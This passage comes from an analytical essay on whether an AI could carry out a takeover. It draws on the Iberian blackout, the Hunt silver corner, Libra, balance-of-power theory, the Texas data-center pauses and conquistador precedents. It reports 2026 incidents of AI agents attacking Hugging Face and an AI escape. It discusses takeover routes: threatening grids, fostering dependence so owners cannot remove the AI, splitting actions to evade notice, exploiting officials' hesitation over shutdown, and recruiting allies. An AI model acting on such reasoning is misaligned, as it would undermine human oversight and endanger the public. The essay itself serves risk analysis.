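| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France, a direct-current line, stops |
| 12:33:29 | The blackout is complete |

The operators' remedy for the swings helped cause the collapse. They reduced exports to France and switched on extra lines. This worked, but each line then carried less power, which raised the voltage. They had also disconnected some shunt reactors when the voltage dipped during the swings. They had to reconnect these manually, and at 12:32 only about 58 percent of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was in use.

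Spanish rules made things worse by requiring renewable plants to absorb reactive power in a fixed proportion to the electricity they produced, whatever the voltage was. When the plants cut their output, they absorbed less reactive power just as the grid needed them to absorb more.

By 12:33:18, Spain had lost about 2,500 MW of generation, equal to 8 percent of what Spain and Portugal were using. Automatic defences then cut off customers as intended, but their designers had planned mainly for a shortage of power, and cutting off customers does not lower a high voltage. Spain lost all 25,638 MW of its demand, and Portugal lost all 5,900 MW.

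The collapse took about 90 seconds, and more than 50 million people lost power. Portugal's grid was fully back shortly after midnight and Spain's transmission grid at about four in the morning. Several Spanish regions tried to restart on their own and failed, so engineers had to bring in power from neighbouring areas.

### Was it really new?

According to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), this was the first time that generators disconnecting one after another amid rising voltage had contributed to a blackout in the continental European grid. But engineers had dealt with the individual problems of high voltage, power swings and disconnecting generators for decades.

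*Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), a commentary from the UK Energy Research Centre, argues that the conditions on the day of the blackout should not have been unexpected or unmanageable. The Spanish grid operator already knew that renewable plants were doing too little to control voltage, and was waiting for the regulator to approve new rules. According to Power Magazine, the expert panel saw very similar causes behind a 2024 incident in southeastern Europe. Balkan Green Energy News reports that another ENTSO-E investigation has since attributed a blackout in North Macedonia to high voltage.

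The operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), puts more weight on bad luck. It blames a series of circumstances that together went far beyond what the N-1 rule covers. According to Digital Substation, the grid had passed its N-1 checks that morning. Checking every combination of failures is impractical, because a grid with 1,000 elements has 1,000 possible single failures, but about 500,000 possible pairs and 166 million possible sets of three. But Red Eléctrica was responsible for the grid, so it has an interest in making the event look exceptional. Spain also let its grid run at almost the voltage at which generators disconnect, which could be noticed without checking every combination.

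The panel's simulations, run after the blackout, suggest that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. The blackout was therefore predictable in the sense that engineers with the right data could calculate it. But ENTSO-E's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025) mentions significant difficulties in obtaining good data from several Spanish companies, even though the panel had a legal mandate to investigate.

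An AI that relied on the official rules would have expected the grid to hold out longer than it did, because some generators had protective devices that reacted at lower voltages than the rules allowed. When the transformer near Granada disconnected, the voltage on its grid side was 417.9 kilovolts, below the upper limits of both Portugal (420) and Spain (435). Nobody was monitoring most of the small rooftop solar systems that dropped out as the voltage rose.

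### Do links make networks more fragile?

In a 2010 *Nature* paper, the physicist Sergey Buldyrev and colleagues presented a theory of sudden collapse, with the Italian blackout of 2003 in mind. In that blackout, failures in the power grid and in the communication network that helped control it made each other worse.

Their model has two networks, and each node in one depends on a partner in the other. A node works only if it is connected to the main cluster of working nodes in its own network and its partner is connected to the main cluster in the other. Suppose that a fraction p of the nodes survives some initial damage, and that each node has k links on average, placed at random. If the final working cluster contains a fraction M of all the nodes, the chance that none of a node's links leads to it is e^(−kM). The node and its partner must both have such a link, so

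M = p × (1 − e^(−kM))².

For a single network without partners, the equation is the same except that the bracket is not squared. With four links per node, a single network shrinks gradually as the damage increases and falls apart only when 75 percent of its nodes have failed. The square makes the linked networks collapse abruptly. About 37 percent of their nodes are still working at the end if 38 percent fail at the start, but none are if 39 percent fail.

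The threshold is exact only for networks like those in the model. In a real grid, electricity divides among all the available lines according to their electrical properties rather than passing from neighbour to neighbour, so one failure can overload a line far away. Control rooms also have batteries, and power stations don't stop immediately when their telephone lines fail.

In a 2017 paper, Mert Korkali and colleagues compared this kind of model with others that calculate the flow of power. They also included the benefits of communication, which lets operators limit a failure while it is spreading. In all but their most extreme version, closer coupling between the power grid and the communication network made the system less vulnerable. In 2012, Charles Brummitt and colleagues had found in a more abstract model that a moderate number of links between two networks suppressed the largest cascades,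 because each network could pass on part of its load, but that too many links let large cascades spread in from the other network.

The Iberian blackout provides evidence for both sides. Telephone systems failed at power stations and local network companies, which slowed the restoration, much as Buldyrev's model would suggest. But power from France and Morocco helped Spain to restart, and the blackout barely affected the rest of Europe, partly because the lines to France disconnected in time. Whether a link adds to the risk seems to depend on what passes through it and how quickly it can be cut. To forecast a cascade, an AI would have to know this about the particular links involved, and it could not learn it from general theory.

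### Why damage is hard to direct

These uncertainties hardly matter if an AI wants to cause a lot of disruption and doesn't care exactly how much or where. CrowdStrike and the Iberian grid operators caused a great deal accidentally. But a takeover plan usually needs more specific effects, such as weakening the people who might resist while sparing whatever the AI needs for itself.

An AI attempting a takeover would itself depend on infrastructure. Its copies run on electricity, and a data center's backup generators run only as long as fuel arrives. Processors wear out, and replacements come from a handful of factories that depend on suppliers in many countries. NotPetya hurt customers most when they had few other suppliers, and buyers of advanced processors have hardly any. In the Sable story, a pandemic disables the human population but leaves the world's GPUs running, whereas a collapsing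 grid would affect the GPUs as well as the people.

People are also better at surviving a blackout than software is. Spaniards and Portuguese spent an unpleasant afternoon and evening without power, but a program can't run on a server that has none. A blackout of several months would be much more dangerous for people, since cities depend on electric pumps for water. An AI with its own power plant and spare parts might outlast the cities, but it would have to acquire both first. It would then have to keep the grid down while engineers tried to restart it, and perhaps while governments used emergency powers against the AI.

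The AI could also threaten to disable a grid without actually disabling it. A threat requires less precision than an attack with a particular aim, and Karnofsky's AI headquarters is supposed to be safe partly because it could do so much harm. But the threat is weaker if the government knows that the AI would lose electricity too.

### Operators who need no attack

All of this assumes that the AI comes from outside. If companies and governments ask an AI to run their grids, ports and warehouses, it can skip the hard steps. The owners have already given it access, it can see how the equipment is really set, and the staff follow its instructions because that is their job. One mistake by CrowdStrike could reach millions of machines in little over an hour because its customers had similarly installed its software and allowed it to send updates.

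Much of the argument from scale is far weaker if an AI already operates the grid, because it gets experience with the whole system every day, whereas an outsider has to extrapolate from a few small intrusions. If the same AI works for many operators, it can also coordinate systems that no human organisation runs together, although a flaw in that AI would affect all of them at once.

A grid can be hard to predict even when people trust its operator. Red Eléctrica had legal authority over the Spanish transmission grid, years of experience and the cooperation of everyone involved, and the whole system still collapsed in a minute and a half. An AI operator might do better, particularly if it could switch shunt reactors automatically. But its experience would come from running the grid with people's consent, and that experience would be a poor guide once it began to use the grid against them,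 because technicians might disconnect equipment and power companies might ignore its instructions.

How much people could do at that point depends on what they can still manage without the AI. After NotPetya, Maersk's volume fell by only about 20 percent, according to Crosignani and colleagues, because employees handled the rest by hand. They could do this because they still knew how the work was done. If an AI has run a port for ten years, few people may still know how to run it, and the owners might keep an AI they no longer trust because removing it would close the port.

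## Institutional reactions to size

The owners of such a port could still turn to their government, which might outlaw the arrangement, seize the port or send in the army. An institutional reaction of this kind is a change of rules, enforcement or alliances in response to an actor's size or conduct, and it can come while the action is still under way. Markets and grids, by contrast, respond according to fixed rules, though the responses may be hard to calculate. Sellers raise their prices when orders come in, and a protective device disconnects a line at a setting that an engineer chose beforehand.

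An AI trying to predict a price can study how prices responded to earlier orders, but to predict an institutional reaction it has to guess what a group of people will decide, perhaps in a situation none of them has faced before.

### The Hunt brothers' silver

In the summer of 1979, Bunker and Herbert Hunt, sons of a Texas oilman, began adding to their already large holding of silver. They bought both the metal and futures contracts, each a promise to buy 5,000 ounces at an agreed price on a later date. The buyer puts down only a deposit, called margin, but must pay in more cash when the price falls.

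In mid-1979, no rule limited how much silver one trader could control through futures. According to *Speculative Position Limits and Metals* (Berkovitz, 2010), Congress created the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) in 1974 to regulate futures markets and urged it to regulate silver effectively, but the CFTC set no limits. An advisory committee concluded in 1976 that limits were of little use. The CFTC's own economists disagreed a year later, but the CFTC still set none. Anyone who studied this record in mid-1979 would have had little reason to expect a crackdown.

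By October, CFTC staff worried that the Hunts owned as much as half the silver traded on the main exchanges in Chicago and New York, according to ThinkAdvisor's *The Silver Crisis* (2009). The commissioners disagreed among themselves and did nothing. The exchanges demanded larger deposits, but this hardly slowed the Hunts because they faced no calls for more cash while the price rose. The Chicago exchange also limited each trader to 600 contracts, or 3 million ounces. The Hunts responded to such limits by trading through several accounts.

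According to *The Silver Crisis of 1980* (1982), a staff report from the SEC, the US securities regulator, the Hunts and their companies held more than 195 million ounces of silver at the end of 1979, about half of it in futures. This was 15 percent of the estimated world stock. The price had risen from below $10 an ounce before August to $34.45, which made the position worth about $6.6 billion, if anyone could have sold that much silver at that price. The Hunts' position was also growing relative to the market because other traders were leaving. Trading on both exchanges had declined substantially, and the average daily price swing had risen from about 1.2 percent in August to 9 percent in January.

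On January 7, 1980, the New York exchange Comex limited each trader to 2,000 silver contracts in total, with a lower limit for the nearest deliveries. It explained that as the available silver shrank, the "previously acceptable magnitude of positions became unacceptable". Traders had built these positions when Comex had no limit.

The price kept rising and passed $50 on January 17. Around January 21, according to the bullion dealer Monex, both exchanges allowed traders only to close existing positions, a rule that lasted about two months. People could still buy bars, but anyone selling futures could now find a buyer only among traders who had bet on a fall and wanted to get out. A critic quoted in Financial Advisor's *Hunt's Death Revives Memory of Billions Lost on Silver Wager* exaggerates in describing this as "basically outlawing the buying of silver". By the end of January silver was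 down to about $34.

Silver then traded between $31 and $38.50 until early March, so the ban on new positions can't fully explain the collapse that followed. High interest rates had also made it expensive to hold silver with borrowed money. From March 10, the price fell from $29.75 to $10.80 in 14 business days. If the Hunts still held as many futures as they had at New Year, each one-dollar drop in the price would have cost them almost $100 million in cash. They borrowed from brokers and banks until March 25 and 26, when they stopped paying. By then they owed about $1.75 billion on silver, not counting margin calls.

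Size also brought the Hunts some help. For six days, officials feared that their default might seriously disrupt the American financial system. On March 26, Comex cut its margin requirements by a third at the request of Bache, one of the Hunts' brokers. The cut freed about $80 million for Bache. A group of banks later provided a $1.1 billion loan through the family's oil company.

The Hunts and others alleged that some exchange governors had voted for the restrictions because they or their employers had bet on a lower price. A CFTC review found no proof of this. Still, a trader trying to forecast those votes would have wanted to know what positions the governors held, which he could not have learned from past prices. The CFTC was far slower than the exchanges. It approved their limits on April 4, after the crash, and charged the Hunts with manipulation only in 1985, as the Los Angeles Times'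 *Hunt Brothers Accused of Manipulating Silver Futures in ’79 and ’80* reported.

The Chicago limits had given the Hunts about three months' warning that exchanges might act. They could have foreseen some hostile rule, but they had no good way to predict what it would be, what day it would come, or that the same exchange would ease its terms two months later.

### Libra

By 2019 many small firms had created digital tokens, including stablecoins, whose issuers promise to keep their value steady against ordinary money. That June, Facebook announced a stablecoin called Libra, which an association of companies would run. The technique was familiar, but Facebook had more than two billion users, and the plan drew a reaction before any Libra had been issued.

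Within about two weeks, leading Democrats on a congressional committee asked the company to stop work. In September, France and Germany jointly declared that no private company could claim a power over money that belongs to states. PayPal, Visa and Mastercard left the project in October, and the G7 group of rich democracies said no global stablecoin should start operating until regulators had dealt with the risks. The association scaled back its plans, changed the name to Diem, and sold its assets in early 2022 without launching a coin.

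Governments opposed Libra, Facebook's planned digital currency, for reasons besides its size. Facebook had just been through a scandal over its users' privacy, and many politicians distrusted it. Meanwhile, other companies' stablecoins grew to more than $200 billion, and in 2025 the United States passed a law that regulates them instead of stopping them. Governments seem to have objected less to the number of tokens than to a company they already disliked announcing plans for a sudden jump in scale. An AI that wanted to issue its own money could take Libra as a warning or the later growth of stablecoins as encouragement, and it would have only a handful of cases to learn from.

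### Does great power provoke a coalition?

When Fodor writes of blockades and sanctions, he assumes that governments will act together against an AI that holds territory. A theory in international relations seems to support him. *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007) tests a version in which no state comes to dominate a system of several states, because the other leading states see the danger and act to check it. They can form an alliance or strengthen themselves, for example by copying the strongest state's weapons and institutions.

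Modern Europe fits this balance-of-power theory fairly well, since coalitions eventually defeated both Napoleon and Hitler. But scholars built the theory from European history, so that history can't show that it holds elsewhere. Kaufman, Little, Wohlforth and six colleagues therefore examined eight cases outside modern Europe, including Assyria, ancient India, Rome and early modern East Asia, in a book and in the article *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007). They found that one state repeatedly came to dominate. In China, for instance, the state of Qin had conquered all its rivals by 221 BCE.

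One reason is free-riding. Suppose that five states face a rising power and that stopping it is worth 100 to each of them. Joining the resistance costs a state 30 and raises the chance of success by 20 percentage points. If all five join, success is certain and each is better off by

100 − 30 = 70.

But whatever the others do, a state that joins gains only 20% × 100 = 20 in expected benefit and gives up 30. Each state therefore does better by staying out, and if they all do, the rising power wins. A state with twice as much at stake gains 40, more than the 30 it gives up, so it joins. This fits the theorists' expectation that a rising power's neighbours are the most likely to resist it.

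States may also recognise the threat too late. Kaufman and colleagues point out that several powers may want to dominate at once, so leaders can't be sure which is the most dangerous, and weakening one may clear the way for another. Other rulers prefer to bargain. They may join the rising power for a share of the spoils, or accept mild domination because they fear destruction if they fight. A clever conqueror keeps its opponents from uniting by offering such deals to only some of them.

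The Duck of Minerva blog post *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?*, by a scholar who had reviewed four books on the subject, concludes that the evidence contradicts the strong versions of the theory. It says the evidence might support a weak version, in which relative power strongly influences what states do but does not necessarily produce a balance.

This is evidence against relying on a coalition to stop an AI. It doesn't show that takeover is easy, because Kaufman and colleagues count a system as dominated once a single state controls most of it. Even Rome bordered the Parthian Empire, and Assyria eventually fell, whereas a takeover has to be irreversible. An AI could make bargaining attractive by offering governments new medicines, or weapons to use against one another. But people resist foreign rule more fiercely when they are attached to an identity of their own, and an AI would be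 more foreign than any past conqueror. An AI couldn't learn from eight cases about kings and city-states how these considerations would balance out.

### Texas pauses its data centers

In 2026, Texas reacted to the growth of AI itself. By August, companies had asked to connect more than 1,800 projects to the state's power grid, about 90 percent of them data centers, according to the National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*. Together the projects would need more than 474 gigawatts, while the highest demand the grid has ever met is a little over 90.

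Governor Greg Abbott ordered a review on June 10 and an audit on August 3. The same day, the grid operator, ERCOT, suspended its first group study of large users and stopped approving the start-up of data centers and cryptocurrency mines of 75 megawatts or more. Mondaq's *Texas Governor Directs A Halt On Data Center Permitting With State Agency* (2026) reports that on September 21 Abbott also told the state's environmental regulator to halt data-center permits until the audit was complete.

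Much of the requested load existed only on paper. The chairman of the state's utility commission expected that "a lot of that load will not actually come here." Kern (2026), in *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase Project*, notes that a new state law makes applicants disclose duplicate requests elsewhere in Texas. When ERCOT sorted the requests in September, it excluded 373 projects totalling 302 gigawatts from the group study. But the pause applied to real projects too. The owner of a single 80-megawatt data center, which is less than a thousandth of the grid's peak demand, could not get approval to switch it on because of how much everyone else had requested. An AI that keeps its own purchases small can likewise be affected by an institution's reaction to total demand.

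The pause was weaker than it sounded. In August, Cobler (2026) reported in *Data center audit lacks specifics even as Gov. Abbott, industry leaders tout* that policy watchers doubted the audits would do much to curb growth. Kern cites two campaign groups' finding that, within days of the September order, regulators mailed preliminary approvals for three gas-fired power projects for data centers. Abbott's press secretary replied that no permits had been approved. Companies can also avoid the grid altogether by building their own power plants, as Chevron plans to do for a Microsoft data center.

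The permit freeze ended on November 16, more than three weeks before ERCOT's audit reports were due. One of the first new permits apparently went to SpaceX, for a $24 billion project. As of November 28 there was no public sign that ERCOT had lifted its own pause. By then Abbott had lost re-election to Gina Hinojosa, which Fox 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* calls "a stunning upset". Hinojosa takes office in January 2027 and has promised an immediate moratorium.

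In the spring of 2026, anyone planning to expand in Texas would have needed to foresee two pauses, the early end of one of them, and the result of an election. ERCOT's load studies would not have helped them predict these events.

### After the summer's incidents

OpenAI and Anthropic were the first to react to the intrusions by their agents. OpenAI had traced the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents by July 20. Axios reported that on August 18 OpenAI announced it had paused part of its training for two weeks. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. After the escape of September 20, OpenAI paused training and tool use for its most capable models. On September 28, Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI was shelving the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

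A company can stop a training run completely, which no regulator had managed by then. But the companies themselves decided what to pause and when to resume. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, the most capable model it had sold, on September 3, between its two pauses.

Governments took longer and did less. On September 29, 80 days after the attack on Hugging Face began, leaders of six technology companies signed an accord at the White House that covers internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. News broke the next day that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, was investigating the AI companies (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). According to Axios, that investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, so the attack can't have prompted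 it.

The FTC then went further. In mid-October it subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents about security incidents and safeguards, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. Eight state attorneys general had sued OpenAI the day before. A subpoena can force a company to hand over documents, but it doesn't shut down a model. National Law Review's *Rogue AI Agents Probed* points out that the FTC can act under an existing law against unfair or deceptive business practices. An AI that watched only for new AI laws would miss this kind of reaction.

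The closest thing to a coalition was an agreement between two rivals, the United States and China, to talk about AI. On September 25, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November. The channel could save days in an emergency, but it doesn't commit either government to do anything about an AI.

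Governments would presumably react more strongly to an AI takeover attempt if they recognised it, so the mild reactions of 2026 are weak evidence of how they would respond to one. Institutions may also learn from each incident to act faster in the next.

### Switching off more than a server

Institutional reactions can also become harder to predict as they get larger. People switch off servers every day. A server's owner has the authority to do it, loses only that machine's work, and can switch it on again. If an AI had copies in many countries, governments might consider a much larger shutdown.

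*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper for the American research organisation RAND, examines three last resorts against an AI that has spread around the world: electromagnetic pulses from high-altitude nuclear explosions, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialised AI tools sent against the rogue AI. According to a summary in Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI* (2025), none is reliable, and each involves great uncertainty, severe obstacles and catastrophic harm to bystanders.

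The cost of a global shutdown is hard to estimate from smaller shutdowns. Egypt's government cut off nearly all of the country's internet for five days in 2011, but the rest of the world's networks kept running, and Egyptian companies could reconnect to them afterwards. Spain restarted its grid with power from France and Morocco. After a global shutdown, no country would have a working neighbour, and engineers would have to coordinate the repair without the network they were repairing. Scaling up Egypt's losses to the size of the world economy could therefore greatly underestimate the cost.

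A global shutdown would also need nearly everyone's cooperation. Small chances of failure add up, as with the hundred things that must go right at a power station. If each of 190 countries independently had a 99 percent chance of carrying out its part, the chance of all of them doing so would be only 15 percent, and one failure might be enough for an AI with copies everywhere to survive. Countries that stayed online would also keep their banks and hospitals working while others endured the disruption, which is another case of free-riding.

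Delay makes choosing a response harder. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior American officials advising the president during a global cyberattack. They learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible only in the second turn, about a week later in the game. Working out who was behind the attack emerged as a key need. In a real attack, the AI could keep copying itself during that week, and a response that would have been enough at the start might be too small by the end.

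The officials' problem can be put in one line. If p is the chance that the AI really is attempting a takeover, s the chance that a shutdown would stop it, L the loss from a takeover and C the cost of the shutdown, then shutting down is worthwhile when

p × s × L > C.

For a single server, C is so small that even slight suspicion justifies shutting it down. For the internet, C is enormous and nobody knows s, so reasonable officials could disagree about how large p must be before they act. An AI that hoped they would hesitate would have to guess their estimates of all four numbers and which officials would win the argument.

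## Whether a large action can be divided into small ones

An AI could try to avoid that argument among officials by never doing anything large enough to start it. It would make a thousand small purchases instead of one worth a tenth of the market, and it would hire people one at a time. If this works, most of the problems of scale go away. A large action is decomposable if someone can split it into small actions that each have the same effect when done together as when done alone.

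The case for thinking that a takeover can be divided into small actions is that every large undertaking consists of small tasks, so only the number of ordinary tasks would be unprecedented. A supermarket chain that opens its thousandth shop signs a lease, hires a manager and orders shelves, just as it did for the first. An AI would likewise write emails, rent servers, pay invoices and look for flaws in software. People have done each of these things millions of times, so the AI would know how often they fail and how to respond. If a task was larger than past experience covers, the AI would split it again. It wouldn't need to foresee how the whole takeover would go, because it could look at the result of each step before choosing the next.

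### Would an AI be good at the parts?

Some sceptics doubt that an AI would do each task well. They expect training to remove only the flaws that hurt an AI at its intended job. The remaining flaws would be like Bobby Fischer's belief in conspiracy theories, which did no harm to his chess. Companies don't build AIs to conquer the planet, so these sceptics expect AIs to be bad at it.

One reply is that companies will train AIs in almost everything a conqueror needs. They want systems that can plan strategy, negotiate, protect networks, design machines and run large organisations, and running a multinational company is much closer to seizing power than playing chess is. This is a good answer for the separate skills, but it assumes that an AI with all of them could combine them into a takeover, which no company will let it practise.

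Sceptics also point out that no human excels at everything. Suppose that a conqueror has to be among the best 0.1 percent in each of eight fields. If the eight talents were unrelated, the chance that a given person qualifies would be

0.001^8 = 10^−24,

so we would not expect to find anyone like that among eight billion people. If the talents always went together, one person in a thousand would qualify. AI models have tended to improve at many tasks at once from one generation to the next, so the odds for an AI are probably much better than for a person.

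Dividing a takeover into smaller tasks also means that no single system has to be good at all of them. Three specialists in a relay will beat the best triathlete, and an AI could similarly give each task to a specialised system. But each of those systems would have to share the goal of a takeover or fail to detect it, and the AI already has the same problem with human recruits.

### Many tries at the parts, one at the whole

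The fallacy of composition is assuming that a whole has some property because its parts have it. Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026) gives the example of a company that sells athletic shoes. Its founders can design a bad shoe, throw it away and design another, but if the company runs out of money, they can't start it again. Similarly, France could lose many fights with German soldiers without losing the country. Its generals expected an army to need at least three days to cross the Ardennes forest, and more probably a week. In 1940 the Germans crossed faster than the French could respond, and France fell before it could apply what it had learned.

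Yudkowsky's example of space probes is more relevant to the idea that an AI can check each step and correct its course. In November 1982, engineers sent the Viking 1 lander on Mars a software update to protect its ageing battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could not receive another update to fix the mistake.

A second probe, Mars Observer, went silent in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours had leaked past a valve for eleven months and exploded when the engine restarted. Presumably no single day's leak would have done any harm, so a planner who judged each day separately would have seen nothing wrong.

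Yudkowsky is warning people who hope to align superintelligent AI, which means giving it goals that are safe for humans. He thinks they will get only one try, though they can experiment on weaker AIs as often as they like. Some commenters on his essay replied that the danger depends on how much people learn from the earlier experiments, and that his examples can't settle this. That seems right, since engineers have also succeeded at many things on the first attempt.

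The argument can be extended to an AI's own plan, since the AI would also have practised only the parts and might get only one try. However, another commenter observes that attackers in a war also have only one try, and Germany's attack worked. The German plan only had to be good enough to beat the French, not perfect. Inferring that a plan will succeed because its parts do is the fallacy of composition, but the plan may still succeed, depending on how the parts combine.

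### When division works

Dividing a large action into small ones works if the effects of the parts add up, the parts fail independently, and other people respond to each part rather than to the total.

Serving many unconnected customers comes close to meeting all these conditions. Suppose an AI keeps the books for 10,000 small shops in different towns. Each shop pays the same fee, so 10,000 shops bring in 10,000 times as much as one. If each has a 5 percent chance of leaving in a given month, independently of the others, the AI can expect to lose 500, with a standard deviation of about 22. Growth makes the result more predictable in this case, since an AI with only ten customers could easily lose none or a fifth of them.

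The calculation is very sensitive to the assumption of independence. If n customers each leave with probability p, and ρ is the correlation between any two of them, the variance of the number who leave (the square of the standard deviation) is

n × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ).

Suppose ρ is just 0.01, perhaps because all the shops rely on the same software and would all hear about a serious error in it. With ten shops, this correlation raises the standard deviation by about 4 percent, too little to notice. With 10,000, it raises the standard deviation tenfold, from 22 to 219. An AI that had tested its business on ten shops would almost certainly not have detected the correlation.

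### Split orders in Tokyo

The best evidence on division comes from financial markets, because large investors already split their orders and exchanges record the pieces. In *The "double" square-root law*, Maitrier, Loeper and colleagues (2025) studied the 100 most easily traded shares and funds on the Tokyo exchange, using records from 2012 to 2018 that identify each trader. Traders typically split an order for up to 1 percent of a day's volume into about ten pieces. For 10 percent of the volume, they used many more pieces and usually took about an hour and a half. The price change still grew with the square root of the total quantity, and the number of pieces and the time taken made little difference.

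The pieces themselves show why. A single order for a quantity q pushes the price up in proportion to √q, and the push then fades as the inverse square root of the number of orders the trader has placed since. After n equal orders, what remains of all the pushes is proportional to roughly

√q × (1 + 1/√2 + 1/√3 + … + 1/√n) ≈ √q × 2√n = 2 × √(n × q).

Since n × q is the total quantity, the number of pieces hardly matters. The exact formula corrects for the first few orders, and with that correction the price rises about a third more when the same total is cut into fifty pieces instead of ten.

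So the effect of the large action isn't the sum of the effects the small ones would have alone. In the earlier example, a hundred $1 million orders would cost a total of $29,500 in price impact if each had the effect it has alone, but they cost about $295,000 if one buyer places them all on the same day.

An AI probably couldn't reduce its effect on the price by having its copies trade through separate accounts. Maitrier and colleagues tested something similar by randomly shuffling traders' identities, so that each invented trader's orders really came from unrelated people. When they assembled large orders from these pieces, the price followed the same square-root curve. They conclude that the market responds to trades regardless of who makes them or why. The test isn't quite conclusive, because real investors were often trading in the same direction at the same time, and their orders moved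 the price too.

When an order is split into more than about fifty pieces, the price rises less than the formula predicts, as Bucci and colleagues also found for very large orders. The reason may again be that traders choose favourable moments, but Maitrier and colleagues also suggest that others may recognise a large buyer and offer to sell. Being noticed would then help the buyer, whereas it probably hurt the London Whale. Either way, an AI couldn't extrapolate the effect of a very large order from the pieces alone.

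### Applying the test to a takeover

Some reporting rules also cover divided actions. In the United States, splitting a cash deposit to stay under the $10,000 reporting threshold is a crime, even if the money was earned legally. Investors who act together count as a single owner under the rule that requires disclosure of shareholdings above 5 percent. An AI that divides its actions to avoid attention may therefore draw attention by doing so.

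The table applies the test to four actions that could be part of a takeover.

| Action | Do the effects add up? | Do the parts fail independently? | Do others respond to each part alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving unconnected customers | Yes, until few possible customers are left | Mostly, unless they share a fault | Usually |
| Buying shares in small lots | No, each lot raises the price of the next | No, a fall in the price hurts every lot | No, sellers respond to all the buying |
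| Hiring strangers for errands | Roughly | No, if they all believe the same story | Only until somebody connects the errands |
| Breaking into power stations | Only until the grid collapses | Only if the equipment differs | No, one discovery warns other owners |

Serving customers is the easiest of these actions to divide into small ones, but it also looks the least like a takeover. An AI could earn a lot of money this way without anyone losing the ability to switch it off. The AI can't take that ability away from all of humanity by harming one person at a time while everyone else carries on as before.

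A takeover might happen gradually if people hand control to an AI. Each port owner who lets an AI run operations makes a small decision for ordinary reasons. If one port depends on the AI, ships can use another, but if every port does, there is no alternative. The combined effect is then larger than the sum of the separate effects, which favours the AI, and each owner may respond only to their own part. A regulator might still look at the total, as Texas did with its data centers. I think this is the most plausible way to divide a takeover into small actions, but it depends on people's choices at least as much as on the AI's plan.

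### Growing slowly

An AI could also spread its actions over years. In *Rogue AGI Embodies Valuable Intellectual Property*, Xu and Shulman (2021) compare an AI that has escaped from its developer to an employee who leaves a trillion-dollar hedge fund with $100 million, a ten-thousandth of the fund's money. If his money doubles every year relative to the fund's, he needs about 13 years to catch up, because 13 doublings multiply it by roughly 8,000. A reader pointed out that with ordinary returns, such as 10 percent a year against the fund's 5, catching up would take nearly two centuries.

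Xu and Shulman think the AI could get rich faster by selling copies of itself. If it cost a trillion dollars to train, a rival company might pay between $50 billion and $1.5 trillion for a copy. They may be right, but nobody has ever made such a sale, so the AI would be giving up the familiar small steps that were supposed to make its plan reliable. Each further copy would also sell for less, because the companies that bought copies would compete with one another.

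The East India Company grew from a business into a government. English merchants founded it in 1600, and for a century and a half it mostly traded, rented land for its trading posts and hired guards. In 1757 its officer Robert Clive defeated the ruler of Bengal at Plassey with about 3,000 men against perhaps 50,000, after conspiring with one of the enemy commanders, Mir Jafar. In 1765 the Mughal emperor granted the Company the right to collect Bengal's taxes, which paid for more soldiers. By the 1850s it ruled most of India, directly or through dependent princes.

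Indian rulers mostly dealt with the Company one at a time, as the decomposition argument would suggest. When several of the strongest combined against it around 1780, it made peace with them separately. But the Company had also gone to war with the Mughal empire in 1686, when the empire was much stronger, and had to ask for pardon and pay a fine. It succeeded later largely because the empire had since broken up, which the Company had not caused.

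People in London also responded to the Company's total size, and from 1773 Parliament placed it under increasing government supervision. In 1857 most of the Indian regiments in its Bengal army rebelled or came close to rebelling within a few months, so the parts did not fail independently. The British government took over the Company's territories a year later. Ordinary steps did add up to a conquest in this case, but the founders hadn't planned one, and the Company lost the territory it had conquered.

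### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

Other conquerors were much faster. Kokotajlo (2020) argues in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* that a small force can conquer a large region with only modest advantages in technology and cunning. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and took little more than two years to conquer the Aztec empire, which had several million people. Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers and captured the emperor at their first meeting. Afonso de Albuquerque seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, usually with about a thousand European soldiers and sometimes against enemies with more cannons.

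Critics reply that disease was a large part of why the conquistadors won. Smallpox killed a large part of the Aztec population during the war, and the Incas were suffering from a plague and a civil war. Kokotajlo at first conceded that his conclusion might hold only in times of chaos, but he withdrew the concession after reading three history books. He also said in a talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, that further reading had not changed his overall opinion.

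If disease destroyed nine-tenths of an empire's strength, an invader outnumbered 10,000 to one would still be outnumbered 1,000 to one. But an empire that has lost many of its commanders may be unable to use its remaining soldiers, so the number of deaths understates the damage. Afonso's victories are better evidence for Kokotajlo's argument, since plague played no part in them.

The conquerors also had many local allies. In the final assault on the Aztec capital, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 allies, so the Spaniards made up around 1 percent of their own side. Kokotajlo counts this as diplomatic skill, and an AI might find allies in the same way. The allies treated the Spaniards as the small force they then were, but the Spaniards later broke their treaties and ruled them too. This is perhaps the best historical evidence that people can fail to respond to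 what a small actor may become. Unlike the Aztecs' enemies, who had no reason to expect a Spanish empire, governments today have at least heard warnings about AI takeover.

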